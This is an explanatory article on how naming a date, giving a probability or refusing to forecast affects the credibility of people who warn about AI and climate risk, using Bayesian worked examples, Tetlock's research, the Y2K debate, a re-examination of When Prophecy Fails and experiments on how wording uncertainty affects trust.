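# Dated predictions and refusals to predict: what each has cost the credibility of people who warn of risk

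## Giving a date, refusing one, and what credibility means

People who warn of a large future risk are eventually asked when it will happen. They can name a date, and will look wrong if it passes quietly, or they can decline, in which case critics may call the warning unfalsifiable, meaning that no possible observation would count against it. Either choice can change the speaker's credibility, which here means how willing a given audience is to act on, fund or repeat what the speaker says. People who warn about artificial intelligence (AI) and climate change have long faced this problem and have tried several ways around it.

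In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would likely arrive during 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. The term means, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the best human researchers in the world and no AI. The group also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to beat top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028.

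Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would kill everyone, but they refuse to give a date. On the book's website, under the heading *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, they write, "We do not pretend to be able to make hard calls". They compare themselves to the physicist Leo Szilard, who warned the US government about nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not have told it that the first bomb would be ready to test in six years. They still want people to act soon.

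### The forms an answer can take

A dated forecast is a claim that a stated event will happen by or in a stated year. Once that year has passed, anyone can score the forecast, provided the forecaster defined the event clearly enough. This is difficult for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that matches people at nearly all mental work, because definitions vary. In *Broad timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain, which hikers can see plainly from below but have trouble saying exactly when they have entered. He notes that a *Nature* article argued in February 2026 that existing AI already qualifies. Two people who disagree about that article would also disagree about whether a forecast of "AGI by 2026" came true.

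Some forecasters give both a date and a probability. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in physics, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within three decades at 10% to 20%, according to the Irish Examiner's *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity*. Humanity's survival over that period would not show that he was wrong, because his estimate implies that survival is more likely than extinction.

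A probability distribution over dates goes further and spreads the forecaster's belief over many years. Two numbers commonly summarise it. The mode is the single most likely year. The median is the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. They can lie years apart, as an invented forecast shows:

| Year | Chance the event happens in that year | Chance it has happened by the end of that year |
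|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 10% | 10% |
| 2031 | 20% | 30% |
| 2032 | 14% | 44% |
| 2033 | 10% | 54% |
| 2034 | 8% | 62% |
| 2035 | 6% | 68% |
| Later (no single year above 6%) or never | 32% | |

The mode is 2031 and the median is 2033. A forecaster who tells a journalist "most likely 2031" is reporting this table accurately, but also thinks there is a 70% chance that 2031 will end without the event. Suppose it does, and the forecaster learns nothing else. Rescaling the remaining 70 points of probability to 100 puts the chance of the event by the end of 2034 at 32/70, or 46%, and by the end of 2035 at 38/70, or 54%, so the new median is 2035. A newspaper could report that the expert's date had slipped by four years, from 2031 to 2035. Two of those years come from comparing a mode with a median, and the other two from updating the median after 2031 passed without the event.

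Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, complained that the *Washington Post* had compared their old modal year with Daniel Kokotajlo's new median, and that several other papers had made a similar comparison. They admitted that they had not displayed the matching figures very prominently. Kokotajlo's distribution from early 2026, for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, had its mode in 2028 and its median in 2030. It gave only a 27% chance of arrival by 2028, and its middle 80% ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. (He and the rest of his group have since moved to much earlier dates.) Ord thinks no single number can represent a spread that wide. He writes that academics may hope people hear a named year as a median, but most people hear "the moment they are allowed to start complaining".

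A projection is a forecast that applies only if a stated condition is met. Climate scientists rely on projections, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, distinguishes them from predictions in its glossary, *AR6 WGI Annex VII*. A climate prediction starts from a particular state of the climate and estimates what will happen, while a climate projection simulates the response to an assumed path of emissions, which the world may not follow. Scoring a projection therefore requires checking whether its condition was met before looking at the outcome. The same applies to the AI Futures Project's 2027 date. If governments or companies slow AI down on purpose, 2027 could end with no superhuman researcher and the forecast would be neither right nor wrong.

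A scenario is a detailed story of one possible future that its writers present as plausible but not certain. The IPCC states in its *Annex I Glossary* that scenarios "are neither predictions nor forecasts". Writers on AI use the term more loosely. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, called their story a "scenario forecast" and said they were aiming for predictive accuracy. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2013), in *AI prediction case study 1*, use "scenario" to mean a claim that certain outcomes follow if certain conditions are met, which is close to what climate scientists call a projection.

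People often confuse two other forms with forecasts of the event. A deadline is a date by which people must act to avoid a harm, and the harm itself may come much later. A refusal to date is a warning in which the speaker explicitly says that the timing cannot or will not be forecast, as in Yudkowsky and Soares's answer. A speaker who never mentions timing has not refused in this sense, because listeners remain free to guess what the speaker believes.

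### Five statements, two of them hard

Imagine a city that draws its water from an aquifer, and five people who are worried about it.

- "The aquifer will run dry in 2034." This is a dated forecast with a single year.
- "If the city keeps pumping at today's rate, the aquifer will run dry by 2040." This is a projection. If the city cuts its pumping and the water lasts, the speaker has not been refuted.
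- "The aquifer will run dry one day, and nobody can tell you when." This is a refusal to date.
- "It could run dry within a decade."
- "We have ten years to act."

Taken literally, the fourth statement means only that the chance is above zero, though it sounds like a dated forecast. Ten wet years would not count against it. It is best classed as a probability by a year with the probability left out, and the missing number matters a lot because "could" covers both 2% and 60%. Speakers often have an honest reason for using the word. Ord observes that people who talk of the world changing in just a few years frequently mean that such a change has a decent chance of happening and would matter enormously, not that it will happen. Listeners may not hear the difference, so a speaker can lose trust when the decade ends without having been technically wrong.

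Replacing the decade with a range doesn't help much by itself. One reader told Ord that he had tried telling friends it "could well be between 2030 and 2040", and most people seemed to find this hopelessly vague. Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out the event before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040. The second half of that wording is an improvement because "probably before 2040" commits the speaker to a chance above one half, and a collection of such claims can be scored.

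The fifth statement is a deadline. The speaker may have meant that after ten years of heavy pumping the aquifer would be past saving, with the taps failing thirty years later. In year eleven the statement is easy to mistake for a failed forecast, because the taps still run. Testing it requires restating it as a projection ("if pumping has not fallen by a certain year, the aquifer will eventually run dry") and checking that against the state of the aquifer, not the taps. The statement also includes a judgement about which losses are bad enough to prevent, which can't be settled by hydrology.

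The gap between the deadline for action and the harm depends on the risk. It can be decades for a slow physical process, but it may be very small for AI. Ord says he forecasts the arrival of transformative AI mainly to learn how long people have to solve the problem of controlling it or to pause its development. On that view, the deadline is the day before transformative AI arrives, or earlier if the solution takes time to put in place.

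### Credible to whom

A person's credibility depends on the audience. A physicist can lose the respect of colleagues and gain a television audience in the same week. It helps to ask what each audience would do differently if it believed the speaker, and what evidence that would leave.

| Audience | What belief leads them to do | What an observer can count | Why the count can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
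| Fellow researchers | Build on the work | Citations | Critics cite it too |
| Funders | Pay for more of it | Grants and donations | Budgets move for many other reasons |
| Officials | Take it into policy | Hearings, bills, rules | An invitation to speak is not a decision |
| Press | Repeat it | Number and accuracy of stories | Ridicule is also coverage |
| Public | Trust the speaker | Survey ratings | Surveys mostly rate whole professions |

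Survey responses about trust are the most direct of these measures. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Annenberg survey finds public perceptions of scientists credibility slips* treats competence and trustworthiness as separate dimensions of credibility, and reports small drops in both among the US public after 2023. A missed date could hurt a speaker's perceived competence by suggesting that they didn't know enough, or their perceived trustworthiness by suggesting that they exaggerated to get attention. Damage to trustworthiness is probably harder to repair.

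A survey rating of a profession is also weak evidence of how people regard its members who give warnings. Carbon News' *Most people trust climate scientists less than other scientists, but not everywhere* (2025) takes its title from the finding of a survey by Omid Ghasemi and colleagues of nearly 70,000 people in 68 countries. *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative*, which draws on a panel of US adults from 2023 to 2025, reports that respondents rated AI scientists below both climate scientists and scientists in general. But the gap came mainly from a belief that AI science is causing unintended consequences, which somebody who warns about AI might well share. So a low score for AI scientists could go with a high regard for those who warn about AI, and it can't be read as a penalty for missed predictions.

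A forecaster's credibility can also change with one audience but not another. In January 2026 *The Guardian* reported that Kokotajlo had delayed his timeline for the possible destruction of humanity. On 30 September, according to the AI Futures Project, he testified before a US Senate subcommittee. The story evidently hadn't made him unwelcome there, though one invitation doesn't prove that senators believed him.

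Attention can also fall without a missed date. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* describes how the public was talking about extinction a few years ago, then stopped as people began using AI for work, school and planning children's parties. That account includes no failed forecast. Blaming a loss of interest on a missed date therefore requires ruling out boredom first.

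A loss with one audience can be a gain with another, mostly because audiences reward different things. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider described the conflict in a 1989 interview with *Discover* magazine. He said that as a scientist he owed people every doubt and caveat, but as a human being who wanted to reduce the risk of disaster he needed broad public support. That required media coverage, which he said meant offering "scary scenarios" and making little mention of doubt. He called this a "double ethical bind" and said that each scientist had to find a balance between being effective and being honest, which he hoped meant being both.

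The later use of the quotation is an example of the problem. In a 1996 article in *APS News*, the newsletter of the American Physical Society, the economist Julian Simon misquoted Schneider as advising scientists to consider "stretching the truth". Simon told the editor about the error after the issue had gone to print. Schneider replied in the same newsletter that even the corrected version misled readers, because critics nearly always left off the last line. He had been talking to a popular magazine about the trouble with popular media, and opponents presented a shortened version to physicists. He recommended using metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and backing up short public statements with longer written ones that contain the caveats.

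Naming a single year is about as far towards the "effective" end as a speaker can go. Reporters can put it in a headline, so the speaker benefits at once. The speaker loses credibility when the forecast expires, and may lose it earlier among colleagues who disliked the missing caveats. Some speakers openly accept this trade-off, whether or not they give a date. Asked about the bluntness of his book, Yudkowsky told Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, that some people might be turned off but that someone still had to say what was happening.

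Careful answers can cause problems too, mainly with officials. A distribution that earns a forecaster respect among statisticians can leave a government doing nothing. Ord imagines a policymaker who finally understands Kokotajlo's distribution and sums it up as "no idea when it will happen", perhaps next year and perhaps six presidential terms away. Ord thinks that is a fairly good summary, but he worries that ministers who hear it will feel free to pick whichever date suits them, like a mayor who is told of a 20% chance of an eruption next year and goes on planning for none.

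### Four communities

The record of dates and refusals is richest in four groups of people.

Early AI researchers were the mathematicians and engineers who founded the field in the 1950s, among them John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and Claude Shannon. Their 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College asked for ten men for two months and suggested that "a significant advance can be made in one or more of these problems", which included getting machines to use language and form concepts. They were promising progress much more than warning of risk. Armstrong and colleagues classify the proposal as a plan, meaning a claim that carrying it out will achieve the goal. One commenter on their study compared the proposal to an industrial project estimate, with its scope, staff and schedule.

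Their case still bears on warnings, because a dated promise can fail when its date passes, just as a dated warning can, and because their main audience was funders, whose reaction can be seen in budgets. It also shows that cranks are not the only people who make failed predictions. Armstrong and colleagues found the proposal well reasoned and its writers as expert as anyone then alive, but still judged its predictions to be very wrong. The comparison has limits. A warning can prompt people to prevent what it describes, so the date may pass quietly because the warning worked. A failed promise can't be explained that way. The person who promises also usually wants money for the promised work, which gives an audience a reason for suspicion that does not apply to everyone who warns.

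Transhumanists hold that people should use technology to push past the present limits of the human body and mind, including ageing. The best known is probably the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who published long lists of dated predictions in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). Transhumanists too have mostly promised benefits, namely much longer lives and machines as intelligent as people, though some have warned that the same technologies could end humanity.

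Climate scientists and campaigners warn that greenhouse gases are heating the planet, with consequences including rising seas and more extreme weather. The scientists mainly publish projections, which the IPCC collects and assesses. Campaigners have to turn these projections into something a crowd or a minister will respond to, and often do so with deadlines.

The last group warns of catastrophe from AI. It includes academic computer scientists such as Hinton and people outside universities such as Yudkowsky, Soares and Kokotajlo. Many of them fear that companies will build superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at nearly all mental work, before anyone knows how to control it. In 2023, more than 30,000 people signed an open letter asking for a pause in AI development. Members of the group agree on much about the danger but disagree, sometimes sharply, about whether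 anyone should predict the year it will happen.

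## How much a missed date should lower trust

People who warn about AI disagree about whether to name a year, partly because they fear a miss would damage their credibility. How much a miss should lower trust depends on how much more likely it is from a speaker who doesn't know the subject than from one who does.

### One forecast, worked through

In the earlier example of the city with the shrinking aquifer, a speaker warns that the aquifer will run dry by 2034. A listener who knows nothing about the speaker gives even odds that the speaker has real knowledge of the aquifer. The listener thinks the aquifer has a 50% chance of running dry by 2034 if the speaker has that knowledge, and a 10% chance if not.

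Suppose 200 such speakers, 100 informed and 100 uninformed, each warn a different city. By the date, the aquifer has failed in 50 of the informed speakers' cities and 10 of the others. Of the 60 speakers who were right, 50 (83%) are informed. Of the 140 who were wrong, 50 (36%) are informed. So the listener's trust, which began at 50%, should rise to 83% after a hit and fall to 36% after a miss.

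Suppose instead that an informed speaker has a 95% chance of a hit. Then 95 informed speakers and 10 uninformed ones score a hit, so trust after a hit is 95/105, or about 90%. Only 5 informed speakers miss, along with 90 uninformed ones, so trust after a miss is 5/95, or about 5%.

| | Informed speaker's chance: 50% | Informed speaker's chance: 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Listener's chance of seeing a hit | 30% | 52.5% |
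| Trust after a hit | 83% | 90% |
| Listener's chance of seeing a miss | 70% | 47.5% |
| Trust after a miss | 36% | 5% |
| Average trust afterwards | 50% | 50% |

If the event has chance *p* when the speaker is informed and *q* when they aren't, a miss multiplies the odds that the speaker is informed by (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*). When *q* is 10%, that factor is 5/9 for a 50% forecast and 1/18 for a 95% forecast.

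The listener's trust after 2034 has to average 50%, the same as today, because a listener who expected to trust the speaker less by then, whatever happened to the aquifer, ought to trust them less already. If listeners reason this way, a dated forecast can't lower trust on average, although it can move trust a long way in either direction.

With the 50% forecast, a speaker who knows they are informed should expect to end up at about 60% trust on average, and one who knows they are uninformed at about 40%. With the 95% forecast, the figures are 86% and 14%. People who know something therefore gain trust on average by naming a date, so audiences have a reason to ask for one.

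If a speaker refuses to give a date, there is nothing to score in 2034, and trust stays at 50% as long as informed and uninformed speakers refuse equally often. Otherwise, the refusal is itself evidence. If 80 of the 100 uninformed speakers refuse but only 60 of the 100 informed ones do, then 60 of the 140 refusers are informed, and trust in a refuser should drop to 43% immediately. Trust in those who give a date would start at 67%, because 40 of those 60 are informed. A missed 50% forecast would lower it to 53%, still above the 43% for refusers, and a missed 95% forecast would lower it to 10%.

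Those refusal rates are invented, and it's debatable which group refuses more. Zucker, in *Against "Nothing Ever Happens"*, argues that people who insist that nobody can know are avoiding the risk of being wrong without committing to being right. He points out that the best forecasters studied by the psychologist Philip Tetlock held views and changed them as evidence came in. But Tetlock's work also gives a reason to be wary of people who volunteer dates. He scored political experts' forecasts over about twenty years, and LeCompte's review of *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock's 2005 book on the project, reports that experts who were more prominent in the media tended to be more overconfident. People who hear forecasters mainly through the press are therefore hearing an unusually bold sample. If informed speakers refuse 80% of the time and uninformed ones 60%, a refusal should raise trust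 to 57%.

### Where the calculation breaks down

The calculation assumes that the listener heard the probability. Many listeners don't, or they round it up to a certainty. If a speaker says 50% and the audience remembers something like 95%, a miss will cut trust to 5% instead of 36%. In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock said that the best political experts gave Hillary Clinton about a 70% chance of winning the 2016 US election. Her defeat should have lowered trust in them, but only mildly. If the alternative is somebody tossing a coin, a miss lowers trust in a forecaster who said 70% from 50% to 38%, and in one who said 99% from 50% to 2%. Experiments can measure how far real audiences depart from these figures.

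One miss is also a poor basis for judging anybody. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, gives the example of a general who expects to win a battle and loses. It is hard to say whether the general judged badly or was unlucky. The standard remedy is to collect many judgements, such as all the battles in which generals gave themselves a 70% chance, and see how often they won. Somebody who warns of a single catastrophe has no such collection unless they also make smaller forecasts along the way.

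Forecasts of human extinction have a worse problem. The 50% average in the table includes cases in which the speaker was right, but nobody would survive a correct forecast of extinction, so everyone who lives to check one sees trust go down. They are right to lower it, since survival was more likely if the speaker was wrong, but the fall should be small when the stated probability was small. If 15%, the middle of Hinton's range for extinction by AI within three decades, is the informed figure and 1% is the uninformed one, three decades of survival should lower trust in him only from 50% to 46%. Trust in someone who had said 95% would fall to 5%. These speakers can earn trust only by forecasting earlier stages that people will live through, such as the arrival of AI that can replace human researchers.

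A warning can also look false because people acted on it. The standard example, still disputed, is the year-2000 computer bug. Programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many systems could read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and the date passed with few serious failures. A US Senate special committee credited the repairs in its final report, *Y2K Aftermath: Crisis Averted* (2000). The economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K Scare* (2005) that much of the effort had been unnecessary, because countries and small businesses that did little also had few problems. Defenders of the spending reply that those who did little often depended less on computers, or received corrected software from suppliers who had done the work. The bug itself was real. An uncorrected hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages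 of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong results on their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

If the city in the aquifer example heeds the warning and cuts its pumping, and this reduces the informed speaker's chance from 50% to 10%, a quiet 2034 is equally likely whether or not the speaker knew anything. Trust should therefore stay at 50%. The speaker can fairly ask not to lose trust, but can't claim the quiet date as a success. Earning more trust requires a comparison with places that ignored the warning, which is why the two sides in the year-2000 dispute argue about countries that spent little. Nobody can make that comparison for a danger to the whole planet.

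### Revisions and excuses

Forecasters who miss usually change their forecast or explain the miss, and an honest revision can sound much like an excuse. The two differ mostly in what the forecaster committed to beforehand. If they published a probability distribution over dates, anyone can work out what it implies after a year passes without the event. In the invented forecast, for example, the median moved from 2033 to 2035 once 2031 had passed. A forecaster who announces that new median is doing what the old numbers required, but one who keeps the same confidence in the theory and offers a reason nobody heard before the date is probably making an excuse.

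In the chapter *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics*, Tetlock describes following experts in real time as events appeared to confirm or refute their conditional forecasts. He compared how far they changed their minds with the change required by Bayes' theorem, the rule behind the trust calculation above. He divided the experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most things through one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and doubt them all. According to LeCompte, hedgehogs whose forecasts failed moved 19% as far as the theorem required, and foxes 59%. After a success, hedgehogs moved 80% of the required distance and foxes 60%.

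If an expert uses the aquifer numbers to judge their own theory, starting from even odds, the theorem requires their confidence to rise 33 points after a hit and fall 14 after a miss. A hedgehog's would rise 27 points or fall 3. Since misses come 70% of the time and hits 30%, the hedgehog gains about 6 points of confidence per forecast on average, when the average change should be zero. The fox's average change is almost zero. Over a long run of forecasts, a hedgehog can therefore become surer of a theory that has done no better than expected.

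Tetlock listed seven defences that experts used after a missed prediction, and found that hedgehogs relied on them more heavily. All seven can be legitimate, as the aquifer example shows.

| Defence | What the speaker says in 2035 | When it is fair |
|---|---|---|
| The test was flawed | "The city cut its pumping, so my forecast doesn't apply." | The speaker stated that condition before the date |
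| Outside shock | "Nobody expected three record wet winters." | The shock was truly improbable, and the forecast had left some room for surprises |
| Close call | "The water got within a metre of the pumps." | Somebody measured it, and the speaker grants rivals the same credit |
| Off on timing | "It will still run dry, only later." | The forecast had left enough probability after the date |
| Unpredictable | "Groundwater is impossible to forecast." | The speaker said so at the start, which would have been an odd way to introduce a date |
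| The right mistake | "Better to save water needlessly than to run out." | The speaker offered the warning as a precaution, and the precaution was cheap compared with the harm |
| Bad luck | "I said 70%, and the other 30% happened." | The speaker did say 70%, and their other 70% forecasts come true about that often |

The right-mistake defence, that a false alarm was the better error to make, matters most for people who warn about disasters. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) contrast Tetlock's forecasting programme, which aims to predict real events with few false alarms, with the view of the writer Nassim Taleb and his colleagues, who want warnings of systemic risk even if many turn out to be false. Both aims are reasonable. But speakers who want room for false alarms have to say beforehand that the warning is a precaution, and state a probability low enough to fit. Someone who says "this will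 happen by 2034" and explains in 2035 that it was only a precaution has gained the attention that certainty attracts while trying to avoid the loss of trust that should follow a missed date.

People who name dates most often defend a miss by saying they were only wrong about the timing. How well this defence holds depends on the probability they left beyond the date. Suppose someone forecast that an aquifer would fail by 2034. If they gave that a 50% chance, they allowed that it might fail later or not at all. If they gave it 95%, they left 5% for everything else, and a miss should remove nearly all trust in the forecast even if the aquifer is still shrinking. Listeners should also ask what the date was for. If farmers sold their land because of it, the timing was the useful part of the forecast, and getting it wrong was a serious error.

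A speaker can't use the timing defence indefinitely. If the speaker's numbers are right, three 50% forecasts in a row will all miss one time in eight. After that, the numbers are more likely to be wrong. Tetlock tested more generous scoring, and LeCompte reports that partial credit for claimed near misses helped hedgehogs, who had more misses to excuse, but only implausibly large credit closed their accuracy gap with the foxes.

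### Always twenty years away

A forecaster can say every year that human-level AI is twenty years away and be consistent. Critics of AI forecasts often say that it has always been twenty years away, meaning that forecasters keep moving the date.

Suppose the event has the same chance *h* of happening in each year, given that it hasn't happened yet. If the median is twenty years ahead, the chance of twenty years without the event is one half. So (1 − *h*)²⁰ = ½, which gives *h* ≈ 3.4%. After a year without the event, the median is still twenty years ahead, just as an old radioactive atom has the same expected future as a new one. The forecaster's date is now a year later, though their estimate of the yearly chance hasn't changed.

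The quiet years still count against the forecast. If the median is always twenty years away, sixty quiet years in a row have a chance of ½ × ½ × ½, or one in eight. A rival who put the median at a hundred years implied a yearly chance of about 0.7%, which gives sixty quiet years a 66% chance. A listener who began with even odds between the two should now give the twenty-year forecaster only a 16% chance of being right. Forecasters who aren't certain of the yearly chance should lower their estimate of it as quiet years accumulate, which moves the median date back by more than a year per year. They can honestly keep saying twenty years only if something else, such as visible progress, raises that estimate.

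The philosopher Bostrom (2014) wrote in *Superintelligence* that people in the 1940s often expected machines with human-level general intelligence in about twenty years, and that the date had since receded "at a rate of one year per year". He called two decades "a sweet spot for prognosticators of radical change" because it is near enough to get attention but far enough away that a series of barely imaginable breakthroughs might have happened by then. Shorter forecasts are easier to check, because a technology that will reshape the world within fifteen years probably already exists as a laboratory prototype. He added that twenty years may be close to what remains of a typical forecaster's career, which limits how much a missed date can hurt their reputation.

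Armstrong and Sotala collected 95 dated predictions about AI for *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), and the most common answer was that it lay 15 to 25 years in the future. That fits Bostrom's description of where the predictions cluster. It doesn't confirm his explanation, since honest forecasters who believed AI had a 3.4% chance of arriving each year would have produced the same cluster. Separating the two explanations would take evidence about the forecasters themselves, such as whether those close to retirement were more willing to name nearer dates.

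Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had already failed. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that the comparison with non-experts was mistaken because of an error in building and interpreting a spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. Their public dataset didn't sort people into experts and non-experts. The error doesn't affect the overall cluster of predictions at 15 to 25 years, which doesn't depend on who the experts were. But anyone who cites the study to show that expertise is useless for predicting when AI will arrive is relying on a result that Armstrong and Sotala have given up.

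Bostrom wrote that early researchers underestimated the difficulty of AI, but that their failed predictions don't show that AI is impossible or how much difficulty remains. The record is a reason to distrust the methods that produced the old dates, and a listener should ask whether a new forecaster is using the same ones. The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 is also much nearer than the two decades Bostrom called a sweet spot for forecasters, so its forecasters will probably still be working when the date passes.

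### When the believers were wrong

All of this assumes that a miss lowers trust at least somewhat, but *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) seemed to show that a miss can raise it among committed believers. This famous book by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter described a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who said she received messages from extraterrestrials. Martin predicted that a great flood would strike on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers first. Festinger and his colleagues joined the group with paid observers, all pretending to believe. When neither saucers nor flood came, Martin announced that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. According to the book, the committed members then believed more firmly than before and began seeking converts, which they had previously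 avoided. Festinger used the case to introduce his theory of cognitive dissonance, the idea that people who hold conflicting beliefs feel discomfort and will change or defend beliefs to relieve it.

Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, went through Festinger's newly unsealed papers and found that the book's main claims were false. The group had been recruiting for months before the date. Charles Laughead, a doctor and Martin's chief supporter, had sent announcements to more than fifty publishers and editors, and the group was planning a book. The researchers had interfered heavily. Martin's followers treated one of them, Riecken, as a spiritual authority, and on the night of the failure he pressed them to admit the prediction had failed, then declared that his doubts had gone. Martin wrote the message explaining why there was no flood only after that. By Christmas Day, one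 of the paid observers saw no recruiting.

The group soon dissolved. In 1955, before the book came out, a UFO magazine quoted Martin as saying that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically. Kelly found no defence of the failed prediction in the 24 volumes of her later teachings.

Other researchers had looked for the effect and generally did not find it. Kelly cites a 1962 study of a Pentecostal group and a 1983 study of a Baha'i group, which lost members, conviction and enthusiasm after its predicted catastrophe didn't come. Two studies of Jehovah's Witnesses found that failed dates hurt recruitment.

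In *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation* (1985), the religion scholar Melton argued that times of testing tend to strengthen religious groups whose prophecies fail. Kelly replies that groups that collapse leave little for scholars to study, so survivors are over-represented. Melton offered five cases of survival, but Kelly found that two of the groups had disintegrated at once, one had lost many members and one case could not be verified.

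Kelly may overstate his case a little. He found no record that Laughead or his wife formally recanted, and infers that they stopped believing from their silence about the prophecy in later writings. Some members did hold to the new message for days. The Debrief's *When Prophecy Fails* quotes a commentator who thinks the study's flaws undermine cognitive dissonance less than Kelly believes, which seems fair, since the theory also rests on laboratory experiments. But the book can no longer support the idea that a failed date strengthens a movement. Martin had predicted the flood without stating any doubt, so by the trust calculation a miss should have destroyed nearly all confidence in the prediction, and within weeks it apparently had.

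Martin kept believing in extraterrestrials and kept working as a psychic. Within two years she told an Arizona newspaper that nobody, not even someone who received messages from space, could know the hour of a cataclysm. Neva Dell Hunter, a rival medium in Detroit, had advised against giving weight to any particular date for the flood. In early 1955, Hunter or her circle excluded one of Festinger's observers from an important séance because the observer was too close to the Laugheads.

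## What experiments show about trust after a wrong forecast

Bayes' theorem shows how much trust in a forecaster should fall after a wrong forecast. To measure how much it actually falls, psychologists give people forecasts of floods, frosts or share prices, some of which turn out wrong, and then ask them what they think of the forecaster.

### When the unlikely happens

In *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, Jenkins, Harris and Lark told 291 people online about an erupting volcano. A volcanologist described the chance that lava would travel 3.5 km as "unlikely", as "20% likelihood", or as both, in either order. Participants rated the expert's knowledge and trustworthiness on five-point scales, learned that the lava had travelled that far, and rated the expert again.

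Ratings fell whatever the wording. They fell least for the expert who gave only a number and most for the one who gave only a word, and the wording accounted for about 8% of the variation in the size of the fall. Ratings fell significantly more when the expert added a number in brackets after "unlikely" than when the expert gave the number alone. In a second experiment, with 243 people and forecasts of a forest fire or flood, ratings fell about as much after "10–30% likelihood" as after "20%". A third, with 246 people, found no significant difference between a wide range and a narrow one.

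Jenkins and colleagues think that "unlikely" directs attention to the event not happening, so people feel misled when it happens. They cite experiments in which people completed a sentence about how far floodwater was unlikely to reach. People tended to choose a distance beyond any in the data they were shown, as though "unlikely" meant "never".

Participants in the volcano experiment were about as willing to evacuate the city whichever wording they had read, and many explained that it was better to be safe than sorry. The city was imaginary, so evacuating had no real consequences for them. In the later experiments, people offered more for home insurance after the flood or fire, again with no overall difference between wordings. A forecaster can apparently lose credibility while the audience becomes more careful about the hazard.

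The finding supports using numbers, but the volcanologist's error was a false reassurance. People who warn of catastrophe worry about the opposite error, forecasting that something will probably happen by a certain date when it doesn't. *Maintaining Credibility When Communicating Uncertainty*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, tested that case with a "likely" event that failed to occur, and found that using numbers gave the forecaster no advantage.

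Another team found the same pattern with a financial advisor, in experiments with 258 and 601 North American adults. The advisor said a share was "likely" or "unlikely" to rise substantially, or gave a matching percentage, and the share then rose or fell. Psychologists often measure the gap between two groups with *d*, the difference between their averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

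| Forecast | What the share did | Who kept more credibility | *d* in the two experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low chance of a rise | Rose | Advisor who gave a number | 0.96 and 0.80 |
| Low chance of a rise | Fell | Advisor who said "unlikely" | 0.80 and 0.46 |
| High chance of a rise | Rose or fell | No difference | |

A forecaster who gives a low percentage therefore gets less blame if the event happens and less credit if it doesn't. The researchers' explanation is that "a 20% chance" still draws attention to the event, so listeners aren't sure which way the speaker is leaning. Hinton's 10% to 20% for human extinction is such a number. If the result carries over, he should expect little credit for keeping his estimate low if thirty years pass without extinction.

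In the second experiment the advisor recommended nothing, but the researchers also asked participants how clearly the advisor had seemed to recommend buying or not buying. Credibility depended heavily on whether this implied advice turned out well. Once the researchers allowed for that, a standard score of the forecast's accuracy had almost no connection with credibility. This could matter a great deal to people who warn of risk, because a warning nearly always implies that somebody should act. However, the experiment involved only one imaginary advisor and one imaginary share, and participants gave their ratings moments after learning the outcome.

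When asked to express "unlikely" as a percentage, participants in the experiment gave an average of 48%. This doesn't fit the idea that most people take the word to mean "never", though the figure is so high that some participants may have misunderstood the question.

### Admitting uncertainty

Speakers often name a single year because they fear a range will make them look ignorant. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments, with 4,249 people, that tested whether stating uncertainty lowers trust. Participants read short news-style texts about matters such as UK unemployment, tigers in India and global warming. Some saw a single figure, some saw the figure with a numerical range, and some saw it followed by a sentence saying it was uncertain and might be somewhat higher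 or lower.

Across the four experiments, giving a range lowered trust in the number slightly (*d* = 0.15) and hardly affected trust in the people who produced it (*d* = 0.03). Expressing the uncertainty in a sentence lowered trust more, both in the number (*d* = 0.55) and in the people who produced it (*d* = 0.21). People who disliked immigration trusted migration figures less to begin with, but they reacted to the uncertainty in the same way as everyone else.

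The researchers then repeated the test on the live BBC News website in October 2019, with an article about unemployment. Among the 1,531 readers who answered questions, those who saw "between 3.7% and 4.1%" beside the headline figure considered it less certain, but trusted it and the statisticians just as much. These readers may have been unusually trusting, since their average rating of the statisticians was above 5 out of 7.

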